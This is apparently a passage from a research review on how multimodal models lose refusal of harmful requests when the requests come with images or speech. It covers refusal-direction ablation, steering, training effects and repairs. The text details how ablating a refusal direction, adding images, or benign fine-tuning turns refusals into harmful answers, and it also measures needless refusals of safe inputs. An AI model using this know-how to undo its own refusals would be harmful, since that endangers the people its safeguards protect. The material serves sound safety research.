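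The refusal component didn't always match behaviour either. Adding a harmful video to a harmful question raised the component in InternVL3.5-8B from 3.7 to 30.2, yet the unsafe rate also rose, from 9.0% to 35.7%. A single refusal direction evidently doesn't capture everything that affects whether that model refuses.

*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) tested ten models and found that refusal depended mainly on the text. Five refused more than 90% of openly harmful requests with any image or none. When the image was harmful but the question was harmless, nine of the ten refused less than 26% of the time, although some of those questions may have deserved an answer. Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused 90.7% of openly harmful requests as text alone and 76.9% when they came with a harmful image. In about half of the cases where the image changed its response, the model referred to the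 image before it complied, as if the request had become a question about a picture.

A model can miss the harm in some inputs and recognise it but fail to refuse in others. When the text is openly harmful, a failure to refuse is more plausible, because the backbone can recognise the harm in words like those it learned to refuse. When only the image carries the harm, it is plausible that the model misses it if the subject is abstract, such as fraud. If the harm is more visible, the video results suggest that models can often identify it and still not refuse.

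The two readings may also differ only in degree. Zou and colleagues' text-trained probes still detected some harmful requests with images, so the models had kept some information about harm. If a model refuses only when the harm signal is strong, a probe could still detect a signal that is too weak to cause a refusal.

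## Whether refusal learned from text works on images and speech

A probe can show that a hidden state contains information, but not that the model uses it. Suppose two components of the hidden state both rise when a request is harmful, but later layers use only the second. A probe trained on the first would separate harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly, yet setting that component to zero would leave every answer unchanged, while setting the second to zero would stop the refusals. Removing a component in this way, called ablation, can therefore show whether refusal depends on it, and researchers have used ablation to check whether the refusal that a backbone learned from text also works on speech and images.

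Ablation can also miss information that a model uses. If several layers carry the same information, the model may recover after researchers remove it from one of them. A small effect therefore shows only that the model can do without the information at that layer. The model may still use it when it is present.

### Ablation in five audio models

In *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, Foo and Lee (2026) tested five models that accept speech. They converted 588 harmful requests from three text benchmarks into audio with a synthetic voice. Each request has a harmless counterpart on the same subject. For example, a request to write malware is paired with one about how security teams contain malware.

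They measured refusal by the first token of the answer. For a request $x$, let $p_{\text{refuse}}(x)$ be the total probability of tokens that typically open a refusal, such as "Sorry" and "I'm", and $p_{\text{comply}}(x)$ that of tokens that typically open a compliant answer, such as "Sure" and "Here". The refusal margin is

$$G(x)=\log\frac{p_{\text{refuse}}(x)}{p_{\text{comply}}(x)}$$

At a margin of 0, the model is equally likely to open with a refusal token or a compliant one. Qwen2.5-Omni, the main model in the study, had an average margin of 6.85 on spoken harmful requests, which means refusal openings were about 940 times as probable as compliant ones.

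The test had three steps:

1. At each layer, Foo and Lee computed a refusal direction from the harmful and harmless spoken requests. The projector has no position that corresponds to the end of the prompt, so there they averaged over all the audio positions of each clip.
2. They removed the component along this direction at every position, in one layer at a time, and rescaled each vector to its original length.
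3. They measured the change in the margin on 238 harmful requests from four categories of harm that they had left out of the first step.

| Component removed from Qwen2.5-Omni | Change in refusal margin |
|---|---|
| Projector, one direction | −0.013 |
| Projector, 16 directions | −0.14 |
| Layer 8 | −0.10 |
| Layer 14 | −2.51 |
| Layer 16 | −7.10 |
| Layer 17 | −9.19 |
| Layer 20 | −5.43 |

Random directions changed the margin by at most 0.02 at any of these places. At layer 16, adding the removed component back restored 95% of the lost margin, and adding the direction to harmless requests raised their margin by 7.24.

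Refusal does depend on the audio, despite the small effect at the projector. In a test of 16 clips, replacing the encoder's entire output with zeros lowered the margin by 4.7, as expected, because the model then has no request to refuse. A plausible reason for the difference is that the projector's output mainly represents sounds and words, which the backbone only later combines into a recognisably harmful request. The projector test could also have missed information about harm that is spread across positions in a more complicated way.

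Probing and ablation gave different results at layer 8. A simple score along the direction separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly, as it did at every backbone layer tested, yet removing the direction hardly changed the margin. When Foo and Lee removed the directions from layers 8 to 15 together, the margin fell by 6.01. Later layers may therefore restore what the model loses at layer 8, but the joint test can't confirm this because layer 15 has a large effect by itself.

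### Directions fitted on text and on speech

Foo and Lee found a text version of the direction by giving the backbone the same requests as text, bypassing the audio encoder. They then removed this text direction at layer 16 while the model processed speech. This had 0.99 times the effect of removing the direction fitted on speech. The reverse test, removing the speech direction while the model processed text requests, gave a ratio of 0.73. The two directions differ, with a cosine similarity of 0.76, but the part they share seems to account for most of the effect on refusal.

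The spoken requests had the same wording as the text, which makes the transfer easier. Foo and Lee therefore tested 47 spoken paraphrases that shared few words with the originals. The direction had 75% as much effect on these as on the original wording, so the result doesn't depend only on particular words.

However, speech has an advantage over images because a backbone can convert it into something like an internal transcript. If Qwen2.5-Omni does this, the refusal it learned from text only has to work on that transcript. Another of the models, DeSTA2.5, receives a written transcript alongside the audio. The results therefore can't show how a threatening tone of voice or a photograph affects refusal, since neither can be put into exact words. Foo and Lee also used only synthetic speech.

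### How much of the effect concerns harm

The harmless requests came from a fixed set of templates, while the harmful ones were worded more naturally, so the direction at layer 16 may partly represent this difference in style. When Foo and Lee refitted the direction with naturally worded harmless requests, removing it changed the margin by only −1.79, a quarter of the original effect. Refitting also reduced the effect at layer 8 to −0.03, so the difference between the layers remained.

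A further control used directions that separated harmless requests from other harmless requests. Removing these changed the margin by 0.47 on average, but removing one of the eight changed it by 1.89, slightly more than removing the refitted direction did. The −7.10 change is good evidence that the margin depends on something in the middle layers, but it probably overstates how much of that dependence is specific to harmful requests.

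A change in the first token also doesn't guarantee a harmful answer. The table gives the change in margin for one backbone layer of each model, along with the share of refusals that ablation turned into harmful answers.

| Model | Harmful requests refused before ablation | Margin before ablation | Change in margin | Refusals turned into harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 100% | 6.85 | −7.10 | 75% |
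| Audio Flamingo 3 | 68% | 2.97 | −4.22 | 24% |
| Voxtral | 60% | 4.08 | −5.56 | 49% |
| Ultravox | 83% | 13.12 | −7.69 | 10% |
| DeSTA2.5 | 87% | 8.18 | −6.03 | 0% |

Before ablation, Ultravox and DeSTA2.5 had the largest margins. Subtracting the changes would leave both margins clearly above zero, which may explain why these models mostly kept refusing. The comparison is rough because the initial margins and the changes come from separate runs. Audio Flamingo 3 is also less comparable because Foo and Lee fitted its direction on the same requests they used to test it.

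All five models refused most of the harmful requests, and Foo and Lee excluded a sixth, LLaMA-Omni, because it refused almost none. Their results therefore describe how refusal works only in models that usually refuse harmful spoken requests. The results are evidence that models can inherit this refusal from text, but they don't show why a model that refuses a written request might answer the same request when it is spoken.

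### Refusal of images depends mainly on text

The closest equivalent for images is *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, which looked for individual neurons that refusal depends on. A neuron here is a single number computed inside a layer. Probes first narrowed about a million candidates in each model to roughly two thousand. The researchers then replaced each candidate's value with its average over harmless requests and measured how much this lowered the probability of the model starting a refusal. They repeated the search up to three times, each time with the neurons found so far disabled, because other neurons can take over their role.

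In ten models, the search with text requests found between 48 and 130 neurons. Disabling them lowered refusal of similar requests by 9 to 33 percentage points. Disabling these neurons was the only intervention that consistently lowered refusal with every kind of image tested. The search with harmful images found at most nine neurons per model, and disabling those changed refusal by no more than 6.3 points on new data.

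The paper calls the text neurons the dominant refusal pathway. They are dominant compared with the image neurons, but many refusals remained without them, so they can't be the whole mechanism. The paper also reports that about five directions capture the difference between refused and accepted text, while images need at least 50. If so, a single direction may be a much poorer summary of how a model responds to harmful images than to harmful text.

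Written words in an image can trigger refusal learned from text. In the same study, ten models were asked to list the steps of the activity shown in an image. InternVL3.5-8B refused 57.8% of the time when the image pictured something harmful and 89.2% when it contained the harmful request in writing. The other nine models also refused the written version more often. Part of the difference may arise because the harm is explicit in a written request but often ambiguous in a picture.

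Changing the text while keeping the image also has a large effect. D'Incà and colleagues took harmful images from HADES and replaced the openly harmful request with a neutral one asking how to perform the activity shown. Refusal rates fell by between 31 and 72 percentage points in five models, including from 89.4% to 17.2% in Molmo2.

### Applying a text direction to images

A model may rarely refuse harmful images even though it holds the information it would need to do so. To test this, D'Incà and colleagues computed a refusal direction $\hat r$ from text alone and used it to steer Qwen3-VL 8B, Gemma 3 4B and InternVL 3.5 8B while the models wrote captions for safe and unsafe images. They replaced the hidden state $h$ with

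$$h+\alpha(\hat r\cdot h)\,\hat r$$

which multiplies the refusal component by $1+\alpha$. A state that points towards refusal moves further that way, and a state that points away from it moves further away.

When steered with $\alpha=1$, all three models refused unsafe images more often than safe ones at most layers. Steering adds no information about the image, so the difference must come from the hidden states. A direction learned from text therefore distinguishes harmful from harmless images, at least to some extent.

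But steering also made models refuse safe images, including 96.4% of them when applied at layer 10 of Gemma 3. D'Incà and colleagues found that both safe and unsafe images had a positive component along the refusal direction, most clearly in Gemma 3. The formula therefore pushed both towards refusal.

They corrected this by measuring the average hidden state $\mu$ for plain images in random colours and subtracting it from every image's hidden state. Afterwards, the states for unsafe images pointed towards refusal and those for safe images towards acceptance. They measured the improvement with a separation score, the average cosine similarity between the states for unsafe images and $\hat r$ minus the same average for safe images. The score rose in all three models.

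The rise in the score is less informative than it looks. Subtracting the same vector from a safe state $h_s$ and an unsafe state $h_u$ can't change the difference between their refusal components:

$$(h_u-\mu)\cdot\hat r-(h_s-\mu)\cdot\hat r=(h_u-h_s)\cdot\hat r$$

The score changes because cosine similarity divides the refusal component by the length of the whole vector. Suppose the first of two dimensions is the refusal direction, a safe image has the state $(10,40)$, an unsafe one has $(12,40)$, and the average for plain images is $(11,37)$. The cosine similarities are 0.24 and 0.29, so the separation score is about 0.04. Subtracting the average gives $(-1,3)$ and $(1,3)$, which raises the score to 0.63 even though the refusal components still differ by 2.

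The subtraction provides a better zero point. The state for plain images lies between those for safe and unsafe images, so the sign of the refusal component becomes useful. D'Incà and colleagues built a steering method called MARS on this finding and used it to compare refusal with and without the subtraction.

| Model | Unsafe images refused, no steering | Safe images refused, without → with subtraction | Unsafe images refused, without → with subtraction |
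|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2% | 4.0% → 1.3% | 26.4% → 43.3% |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.2% | 99.2% → 7.3% | 97.1% → 68.1% |
| InternVL 3.5 8B | 11.2% | 63.9% → 10.3% | 72.8% → 70.4% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 14.2% | 14.8% → 2.2% | 97.9% → 78.5% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 22.9% | 5.3% → 0.6% | 66.4% → 51.1% |

The tendency of safe images to point towards refusal was strongest in Gemma 3, but steering without the subtraction made that model refuse only 4.0% of them. Without steering, no model refused more than 0.5% of safe images. So a positive refusal component, measured this way, doesn't mean that the model is about to refuse.

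### Do images move the state towards refusal or away from it?

D'Incà and colleagues conclude that images share a component that points towards refusal, but Zou and colleagues found that images move hidden states towards "safe". If both are right about the same effect in the same models, the explanation of why images weaken refusal is doubtful.

Yin, Bodin and colleagues (2026) tested five models in *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models*. They took harmful requests that each model refused as text and measured how adding a harmless image changed the hidden state at three layers. In all 15 combinations of model and layer, the average change had a positive cosine similarity with a direction computed from refused and answered text requests. The mean similarity was 0.35, which corresponds to about 12% of the change's squared length lying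 along that direction.

Yin and colleagues don't state the sign of this direction, and reversing the order of subtraction would reverse what a positive similarity means. But they describe the shared axis as running from refusal to compliance, and subtracting the direction raised refusal on average, so their result most likely agrees with that of Zou and colleagues.

They also tested whether the shift affects refusal. With attack images, LLaVA-1.5-7B refused 15.9% of 63 requests that it had refused as text. Subtracting the average image shift at layer 16 raised this to 61.9%, while subtracting a random vector of the same length left it at 15.9%. Subtracting the image shift restored more refusals than subtracting the random vector, by a statistically clear margin, in 13 of the 15 settings.

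The choice of requests and the measure of refusal both limit what can be concluded from the test. The model had refused every request as text, so an image could only lower the refusal rate. Choosing requests this way also favours those with an unusually high refusal component, which would tend to fall after almost any change to the input. Yin and colleagues measured refusal by counting refusal phrases at the start of the answer. When a language model judged the answers instead, it classed between 81% and 95% of the models' answers to requests with images as refusals or deflections, even before the shift was subtracted. Subtracting the shift then gave an average gain of 8 percentage points, compared with 41 by phrase matching.

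The test also does not show that the effect comes from the text refusal direction. In a separate run on LLaVA-1.5-7B at layer 16, subtracting the image shift raised refusal from 15.9% to 34.9%, but subtracting a vector of the same length along the text direction had no effect. At layer 22 of Qwen2-VL-2B, the text direction worked better than the image shift, raising refusal from 20.8% to 52.1%. The share of the harmful shift that lies along the text direction seems to depend on the model and layer.

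The three studies differ in nearly every part of the measurement:

| | Zou and colleagues | Yin and colleagues | D'Incà and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | LLaVA-1.5-7B, MiniGPT-4-7B | LLaVA-1.5 (7B and 13B), Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen2-VL-2B, Pixtral-12B | Qwen3-VL 8B, Gemma 3 4B, InternVL 3.5 8B |
| Task | Harmful and harmless requests with related images | Harmful requests refused as text | Captions for safe and unsafe images |
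| Reference point | Same request with a caption | Same request without an image | Zero, then the average for plain images |
| Text used for the direction | Harmless and harmful requests | Refused and answered requests | Refused harmful and accepted harmless requests |
| Direction of image states | Towards "safe" | Towards compliance | Towards refusal before subtraction |

Most of the conflict may come from the different reference points used. Zou and colleagues measured a change, $\hat r\cdot(h_{\text{image}}-h_{\text{caption}})$, while D'Incà and colleagues measured a position, $\hat r\cdot h_{\text{image}}$. Suppose harmless text requests have an average refusal component of 10, harmful ones have 14, and a harmful request with an image has 11. The image state then points strongly towards refusal when measured from zero, but it is also 3 units closer to "safe" than the text version.

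The same example could explain the refusals of safe images under steering. With $\alpha=1$, the formula would raise even a harmless text request from 10 to 20, well above the average for harmful text. Steering could then cause needless refusals even if images had not moved any request towards refusal.

The conflict is less likely to come from how the direction was defined. Zou and colleagues sorted text requests by content, and D'Incà and colleagues sorted them by both content and response, but both compared harmful requests that were mostly refused with harmless ones that were mostly answered. The two directions have opposite signs but should otherwise be similar in any one model.

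The models might really differ, though. D'Incà and colleagues analysed the position of image states in three models, none of which appears in the other two studies. Zhang, Feng and colleagues also found that adding a blank image made Qwen3-VL-8B more cautious and LLaVA-1.5-7B less so. An actual shift towards refusal in Qwen3-VL would fit its increased caution.

*Safety Geometry Collapse in Multimodal LLMs and Adaptive Drift Correction* (2026) proposes a third explanation, that images and other non-text inputs reduce the separation between harmful and harmless requests along the refusal direction. In its experiments, a stronger shift was associated with a smaller separation and more successful attacks, and counteracting the shift restored the separation. If harmful requests lose some of their refusal component while harmless ones gain some, the measured shift could go in either direction depending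 on which requests were tested. This would also fit the poor accuracy of Zou and colleagues' probes on requests with images, which a uniform shift can't explain.

### Measurements that could settle the conflict

A direct comparison would use LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, with the same harmful and harmless requests for both. Each request would appear as text alone, with a caption, with a plain image and with a related image. Researchers could then measure the refusal component from the midpoint between the two text averages:

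$$c(x)=\hat r\cdot\left(h(x)-\frac{\mu_{\text{refused}}+\mu_{\text{accepted}}}{2}\right)$$

Here $\mu_{\text{refused}}$ and $\mu_{\text{accepted}}$ are the average hidden states of refused and accepted text requests. A positive $c$ means that a state is closer to refused text along this direction, so the sign has the same meaning in both models. The explanations predict different changes in $c$ when researchers add an image:

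| Explanation | Harmful request | Harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| Images move every state towards "safe" | Falls | Falls |
| Images move every state towards refusal | Rises | Rises |
| Images reduce the separation | Falls | Rises |

If LLaVA matched the first row and Qwen3-VL the second, a difference between the models would explain the conflict. If both matched the first row, the reference point would be the likely cause of the conflict. In that case, harmless text requests should also have a large positive $\hat r\cdot h$ when measured from zero, and steering without subtraction should make the models refuse them too.

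An intervention is still needed to show that the change in $c$ affects the answer. Researchers could reset the refusal component of the image state to its value for the text request and leave the rest unchanged. This should restore refusals in LLaVA. If a shift towards refusal is why a blank image makes Qwen3-VL refuse more harmless requests, the same reset should reduce those extra refusals. *When Safety Overrides Vision* (Gupta and Chakraborty, 2026) gives some reason to expect this to work. It found that suppressing a refusal direction in Qwen3-VL-8B restored answers to ordinary image questions, although it fitted the direction on image questions that the model had declined under a cautious instruction.

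## Shifted inputs or changed weights

The leading explanation blames unfamiliar inputs for the unsafe answers. Its main rival blames the changes that multimodal training makes to the backbone's weights. To separate the two, researchers would need the unsafe rate for the same requests under four conditions:

| | Request as text | Request with an image, or as speech |
|---|---|---|
| Original backbone | Baseline | Changed input only |
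| Backbone after multimodal training | Changed weights only | Both changes |

If only the input mattered, the original and trained backbones would refuse text equally well, and an image would weaken refusal equally in both. If only the weights mattered, the trained backbone would refuse text as poorly as images, and the original would refuse both. The original backbone with an image is the hardest condition to test, because it requires a model that can use images with an unchanged backbone.

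### Multimodal training weakens refusal of text

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, measured the other three conditions. They put Llama 2 Chat 7B, a backbone with dedicated safety training, through LLaVA-1.5's two training stages. They first removed any text or image that automatic filters flagged as unsafe, because harmful training examples could have weakened refusal by themselves.

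The model's unsafe rate on text requests still rose from 10.4% to 54.4%, and its rate on requests with images was 96.2%. With Vicuna as the backbone, the rate on text rose from 11.6% to 58.7%, and the rate with images was 97.3%. The Llama model's average score on seven tests of knowledge, reasoning and language was 51.4% both before and after the training, so the training didn't simply damage the model.

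A text request contains no image, so unfamiliar visual tokens can't explain the rise on text. Ding and colleagues, who see visual tokens as the main cause, also found that instruction tuning made models less safe without an image. The changed weights must therefore be part of the explanation.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the type of request. On SorryBench, which mostly asks for harmful help openly, the Llama model's unsafe rate rose from 6.5% to 26.2%. On WildJailbreak, whose prompts use known tricks to get around refusal, it rose from 10.9% to 58.1%. The average is close to the WildJailbreak figure because that benchmark evidently supplies most of the prompts. The trained backbone still handled most openly harmful requests safely, which may be why LLaVA-1.5-7B gave so few harmful answers to VLSafe's text-only requests in Liu and colleagues' tests.

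The further rise from 54.4% to 96.2% is harder to interpret, because the image tests used different requests from the text tests. The image figures may also be too high. Lee and colleagues' average of 97.3% for LLaVA-1.5-7B covers three benchmarks, including MM-SafetyBench and FigStep. Ding and colleagues used a different safety classifier and found rates of 40.5% and 58.6% for the same model on those two.

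### The middle layers matter most

To see where training changed the backbone, Lee and colleagues gave the original and trained versions the same harmful text and compared their hidden states layer by layer. The cosine similarity was close to 1 in the first layers, about 0.5 in layers 6 to 14, and about 0.2 in the deepest layers. Earlier research had found that layers 6 to 14 matter most for recognising and declining harmful requests.

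To test whether these changes affect refusal, Lee and colleagues repeated the instruction tuning with different groups of layers frozen.

| Frozen layers | Unsafe rate, text | Unsafe rate, images | Accuracy on image questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 97.3% | 64.3% |
| 0–5 | 65.3% | 98.4% | 65.1% |
| 6–14 | 41.3% | 91.5% | 65.2% |
| 15–31 | 61.6% | 97.9% | 48.3% |

The unsafe rate fell only when layers 6 to 14 were frozen. Freezing layers 15 to 31 didn't lower it at all, even though this protected more than half of the backbone, including the layers whose hidden states had changed most. This is good evidence that changes in the middle layers are especially damaging to refusal.

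They can't be the whole cause, though, because freezing these layers prevented only about a third of the rise on text. The layers below them were still changing, so the frozen layers received inputs they hadn't been trained on, even for plain text. The figures are also somewhat noisy, since the run with nothing frozen has an unsafe rate of 58.6% on text here and 54.4% in the main results.

Freezing the middle layers lowered the rate by only 6 points on images. Lee and colleagues suggest that freezing preserves refusal behaviour that is mostly suited to text.

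### Repairing text doesn't repair images

Two of their other experiments support this. They trained Tulu 2, a model with the same architecture as Llama 2, on images and then applied preference optimisation with text-only safety data. The unsafe rate on text fell from 64.7% to 40.9%, but the rate on images fell only from 95.4% to 90.8%. When they instead mixed safety data that included images into Llama's instruction tuning, the rate on images fell to 3.1%, but the rate on text remained at 44.8%.

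The results suggest two partly separate problems. Repairing refusal for one kind of input helped less with the other than it should have if the only effect of multimodal training had been to damage one shared refusal mechanism. The model also learned to refuse requests with images while the encoder stayed frozen, so visual tokens don't make refusal impossible.

Lee and colleagues' own remedy is weight merging, which averages the weights of two versions of a model. They trained one version of the Llama model further on safety data and another on conversations about images, then combined them:

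$$\theta_{\text{merged}}=\alpha\,\theta_{\text{safe}}+(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{chat}}$$

With $\alpha=0.4$, merging a weight of 0.10 in the safe version with 0.20 in the chat version gives 0.16. The merged model's unsafe rate was 0.31% on text and 0.72% on images, about as low as the safe version's. Its accuracy on image questions was 61.6%, compared with 42.3% for the safe version and 64.3% for the model before either kind of extra training.

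Better vision may explain less of the improvement in accuracy than it seems to. The safe version scored 60.1% and 64.3% on two of the three accuracy tests but only 2.0% on the third, MME, where guessing between the two answers would give 50%. It had probably stopped answering in the expected form, or was refusing, rather than lost the ability to interpret images.

The value of $\alpha$ was also chosen using the same kind of safety and accuracy scores that measure the result, which makes the remedy look somewhat better than it is. With Vicuna, merging kept the unsafe rates near 1% but left accuracy at 49.4%, well below the 61.1% of the ordinary Vicuna-based model. However, the merged model refused 31.1% of harmless requests that sound alarming, compared with 92.8% for the safe Vicuna version.

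Merging provides little evidence about the cause of the problem, since neither of the two merged versions is the original backbone. The merged model's safety comes from new safety data, so its success doesn't show that the original refusal behaviour was still there to recover.

### A learned habit of complying

Another explanation for the changed weights is that the backbone can still judge what is harmful but learns to comply whenever there is an image. Instruction-tuning data contain many thousands of requests with images, and nearly every response does what the user asked. *Do We Really Need Curated Malicious Data for Safety Alignment* (Wang, Guan and colleagues, 2025) calls the result a compliance bias.

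One test of this was to teach models to refuse without showing them anything harmful. The training data combined 5,000 normal examples with 2,000 ordinary questions about medical images, whose answers were replaced with "I'm sorry, but I cannot assist with your request". After this training, LLaVA-1.5-7B's unsafe rate fell from 96.4% to 5.6% on MM-SafetyBench and from 100% to 0.2% on FigStep. Three other models also ended below 4% on both. These rates come from phrase matching, so the starting values are probably too high.

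LLaVA learned to refuse selectively. Refusals made up 29% of the training examples, so random refusal would have left the unsafe rate at around 70% and substantially lowered accuracy on ordinary image questions. LLaVA's accuracy on two benchmarks of such questions barely changed. Wang, Guan and colleagues conclude that the model could already distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones and only needed to learn that refusing was allowed.

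However, the trained model might have learned to refuse unfamiliar requests rather than harmful ones. The 5,000 normal examples came from LLaVA's own instruction-tuning data, so the model learned from them to keep answering familiar kinds of question. FigStep's requests look quite different, with a list of empty steps printed in the image for the model to fill in. The trained model also refused 11.6% of one set of harmless instructions from another source, having refused none before this training. That is far below its refusal rate for harmful requests, so unfamiliarity probably isn't the full explanation. A good control would put harmless content in the attack formats, such as an empty list of steps for baking bread.

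The repair also doesn't show that a lack of refusals caused the problem. A more direct test is to add refusals to the original instruction tuning and see whether the problem still develops. When refusals made up 2% of LLaVA's data, the unsafe rate on MM-SafetyBench was 58.9%, and with 5% it was 60.1%. On FigStep it was above 99% both times. Even the smaller addition was about 13,000 examples, more than six times as many as in the repair. The proportion of refusals may matter more than the number, as Wang, Guan and colleagues suggest, but these results only partly support the account.

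Lee and colleagues' figures for alarming but harmless requests are also mixed. A model that has become more compliant in general should refuse fewer of these too. Refusals fell from 68.0% to 19.6% in the Llama model, but only from 27.3% to 25.3% in the Vicuna model, although the unsafe rate on text rose by a similar amount in both.

### What refusal of text can rule out

Defenders of the leading explanation can reply that a trained model often still refuses the same request when it is written as text. LLaVA-1.5-7B refuses 75.5% of the harmful text requests in the XSTest benchmark. Wang, Chen and colleagues conclude that Qwen2-VL's backbone doesn't lack safety knowledge. Replacing visual tokens with their nearest word embeddings also lowered the rate of unsafe responses without changing the weights.

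This is good evidence against the claim that training erased refusal altogether, but weaker evidence against the compliance account, which predicts the same pattern. If instruction tuning taught the backbone to comply when it detects an image, the same weights would refuse text requests and answer requests with images. Even a blank image could trigger compliance. Comparing the same weights with and without an image therefore shows that the input matters, but not whether it matters because it is unfamiliar or because training taught the model to comply when an image is present.

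A backbone that never went through multimodal training can't have learned such a habit, so the condition Lee and colleagues didn't test is crucial.

### A frozen backbone that hears speech

The closest measurement comes from an audio model. In *DeSTA2.5-Audio*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained only the module between a frozen audio encoder and a frozen language model. Foo and Lee found that the resulting model refused 87% of harmful spoken requests. Evidently, an unfamiliar kind of input doesn't necessarily undo refusal when the language model is unchanged.

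But the backbone also receives a transcript. The model joins the transcript's token embeddings $E$ to the projected audio vectors $F$:

$$A=[F;E]$$

The model might refuse because it reads the transcript, regardless of any effect from the audio vectors. Lu and colleagues describe the transcript as optional, so researchers could test the model with $F$ alone. However, a model trained with transcripts may understand speech poorly without them, and it would then give harmless answers because it failed to understand the request.

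The way the module learned may also help. For each clip, the backbone first wrote a response $y$ to a text description of the audio and an instruction $p$. Training then adjusted the module to make the same response likely when the frozen backbone received the audio:

$$\mathcal L=-\log P_\Theta(y\mid p,A)$$

This pushes the audio to affect the backbone in the same way as a written description of it. If a description contained a harmful request, the target could even be a refusal. Training a projector on captions puts no comparable pressure on it to preserve refusal, so the 87% may not carry over to a model like LLaVA, even with a frozen backbone.

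The figure also lacks a text baseline. Speech would have weakened refusal if the same backbone refused 99% of these requests as text, but would have had no effect if it refused 87%.

### Harmless training on speech and text

Other audio experiments hold the input constant and change only the weights. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2026) fine-tuned two finished audio models on harmless factual questions, using LoRA on the backbone and keeping the encoder frozen. The researchers trained each model on either recordings or transcripts of the questions, then tested it on 520 harmful requests in synthetic speech. The table gives the unsafe rates.

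| Model | Before | After training on audio | After training on text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 7.69% | 20.19% | 2.12% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.19% | 9.42% | 16.35% |

The encoder's output for each harmful request was the same before and after training, so the changes in the unsafe rate must come from the backbone's changed weights. Changing these weights can weaken refusal of harmful spoken requests even when the training data contains no harmful content. Training on text alone had this effect in Qwen2.5-Omni.

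Training Audio Flamingo 3 on the same questions had opposite effects depending on whether they were presented as audio or as text. Roh and colleagues attribute this to the projector, which they think maps audio far from the text inputs on which the backbone learned to refuse. Training on audio would then change how the backbone responds in a region where refusal is fragile, while training on text would not affect that region. Qwen2.5-Omni passes on the encoder's output with little change, so audio and text might share a region, and both kinds of training could damage refusal.

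This is plausible, but the evidence comes from two models that differ in many other ways. The results also vary a lot between runs. With three times as many audio questions, Qwen2.5-Omni's unsafe rate was only 2.69%, so the gap between its audio and text results may be partly noise. The questions in the table also weren't chosen at random. Training on a random set of recordings of the same size gave lower rates, 13.85% for Audio Flamingo 3 and 5.19% for Qwen2.5-Omni.

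Roh and colleagues also measured the component of the hidden states along a refusal direction. In Audio Flamingo 3, this component at layer 26 fell from about 186 to 34 after training on audio but stayed near its original level after training on text, which matches the model's behaviour. In Qwen2.5-Omni, it fell from about 310 to 37 after audio training and 42 after text training, although the text-trained version gave more harmful answers.

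The Qwen2.5-Omni measurement is much less reliable. Roh and colleagues computed each model's direction from the requests it had refused and those it had answered. Before the extra training, Audio Flamingo 3 had answered 40 of the 520 requests, but Qwen2.5-Omni had answered only one. The Qwen2.5-Omni direction therefore reflects anything unusual about that request, including its subject and wording. A fall along this direction could come from a general change in the model's hidden states.

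The study concludes that the trained models still detect harm but stop refusing. In support of this, a written instruction to refuse harmful requests brought the unsafe rate back to between 0% and 0.6%, even in the versions that had lost the most refusal, so the models could evidently still tell which requests were harmful when told to look for them. The frozen encoder can't show that the models still detect harm, because the backbone might no longer recognise the harm in an unchanged input.

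### How the two causes may combine

Write $U$ for the unsafe rate under each condition. The effects of the input and the weights interact if an image raises the rate by a different amount in the trained backbone than in the original:

$$I=\big(U_{\text{trained, image}}-U_{\text{trained, text}}\big)-\big(U_{\text{original, image}}-U_{\text{original, text}}\big)$$

If $I$ is zero, the two effects add up, and Lee and colleagues' figures for Llama would imply a rate of $10.4+(96.2-54.4)=52.2\%$ for the original backbone with images. A rate near 10% would mean that images weaken refusal only after multimodal training, as the compliance account predicts, while a rate near 96% would mean that the input alone is enough to produce the high rate. These predictions are illustrative, because the text and image requests differed and no rate can exceed 100%.

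There is some reason to expect shifted inputs and changed weights to interact. A blank image made LLaVA-1.5-7B give more harmful answers but made Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3-VL-8B more cautious, so the effect of an image seems to depend on what a model learned in training. The two causes could also be linked because, as Roh and colleagues propose, the position of the projected inputs influences which parts of the backbone's behaviour change during training. If so, it would make little sense to assign each cause a fixed share of the change in refusal behaviour.

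Researchers could measure the missing condition in several ways. They could test the model after caption training, when the backbone is still the original one. The model can't respond properly to requests at that stage, so they would have to measure the refusal component of its hidden state instead of its answers. For a model tuned with LoRA, they could switch off the added matrices and keep the final projector, although that projector was trained with the matrices on.

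A cleaner method would be to train an image projector on responses that the frozen backbone wrote itself, as Lu and colleagues did with their audio module, but without a transcript or caption in the input. Testing it with openly harmful requests and blank images would show whether projected inputs can weaken refusal in a backbone that has never learned to comply with images. The result would apply most directly to projectors trained in this way, so a high refusal rate wouldn't show that the caption-trained projectors in most of these studies preserve refusal.

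## Correcting the internal state at run time

If an image weakens refusal by moving the hidden state, moving the state back should make the model refuse again. Several methods try this while the model is running, without changing its weights. To describe them all in one notation, let $h$ be the state for a request with its image, $h_{\text{text}}$ the state for the request alone, $h_{\text{blank}}$ the state with a blank image, and $h_{\text{cap}}$ the state with a caption in place of the image. All four come from the same layer, and $h'$ is the corrected state passed to later layers.

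### CMRM: undoing the whole shift

CMRM, the method that Liu, Shang and colleagues built on their explanation, removes everything that a blank image does to the state:

$$h'=h+\alpha\,(h_{\text{text}}-h_{\text{blank}})$$

A blank image has no content, so it should cause only the unwanted part of the shift, and the corrected state should still describe the real image. The strength $\alpha$ is usually 1.

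One version of CMRM computes the difference separately for each request, which takes two extra passes through the model. The other computes a single vector per layer in advance, using the first principal component of the differences across a set of sample requests. PCA normally subtracts the average before finding the direction of greatest variation, so this vector may mostly describe how the shift varies between requests rather than the average shift.

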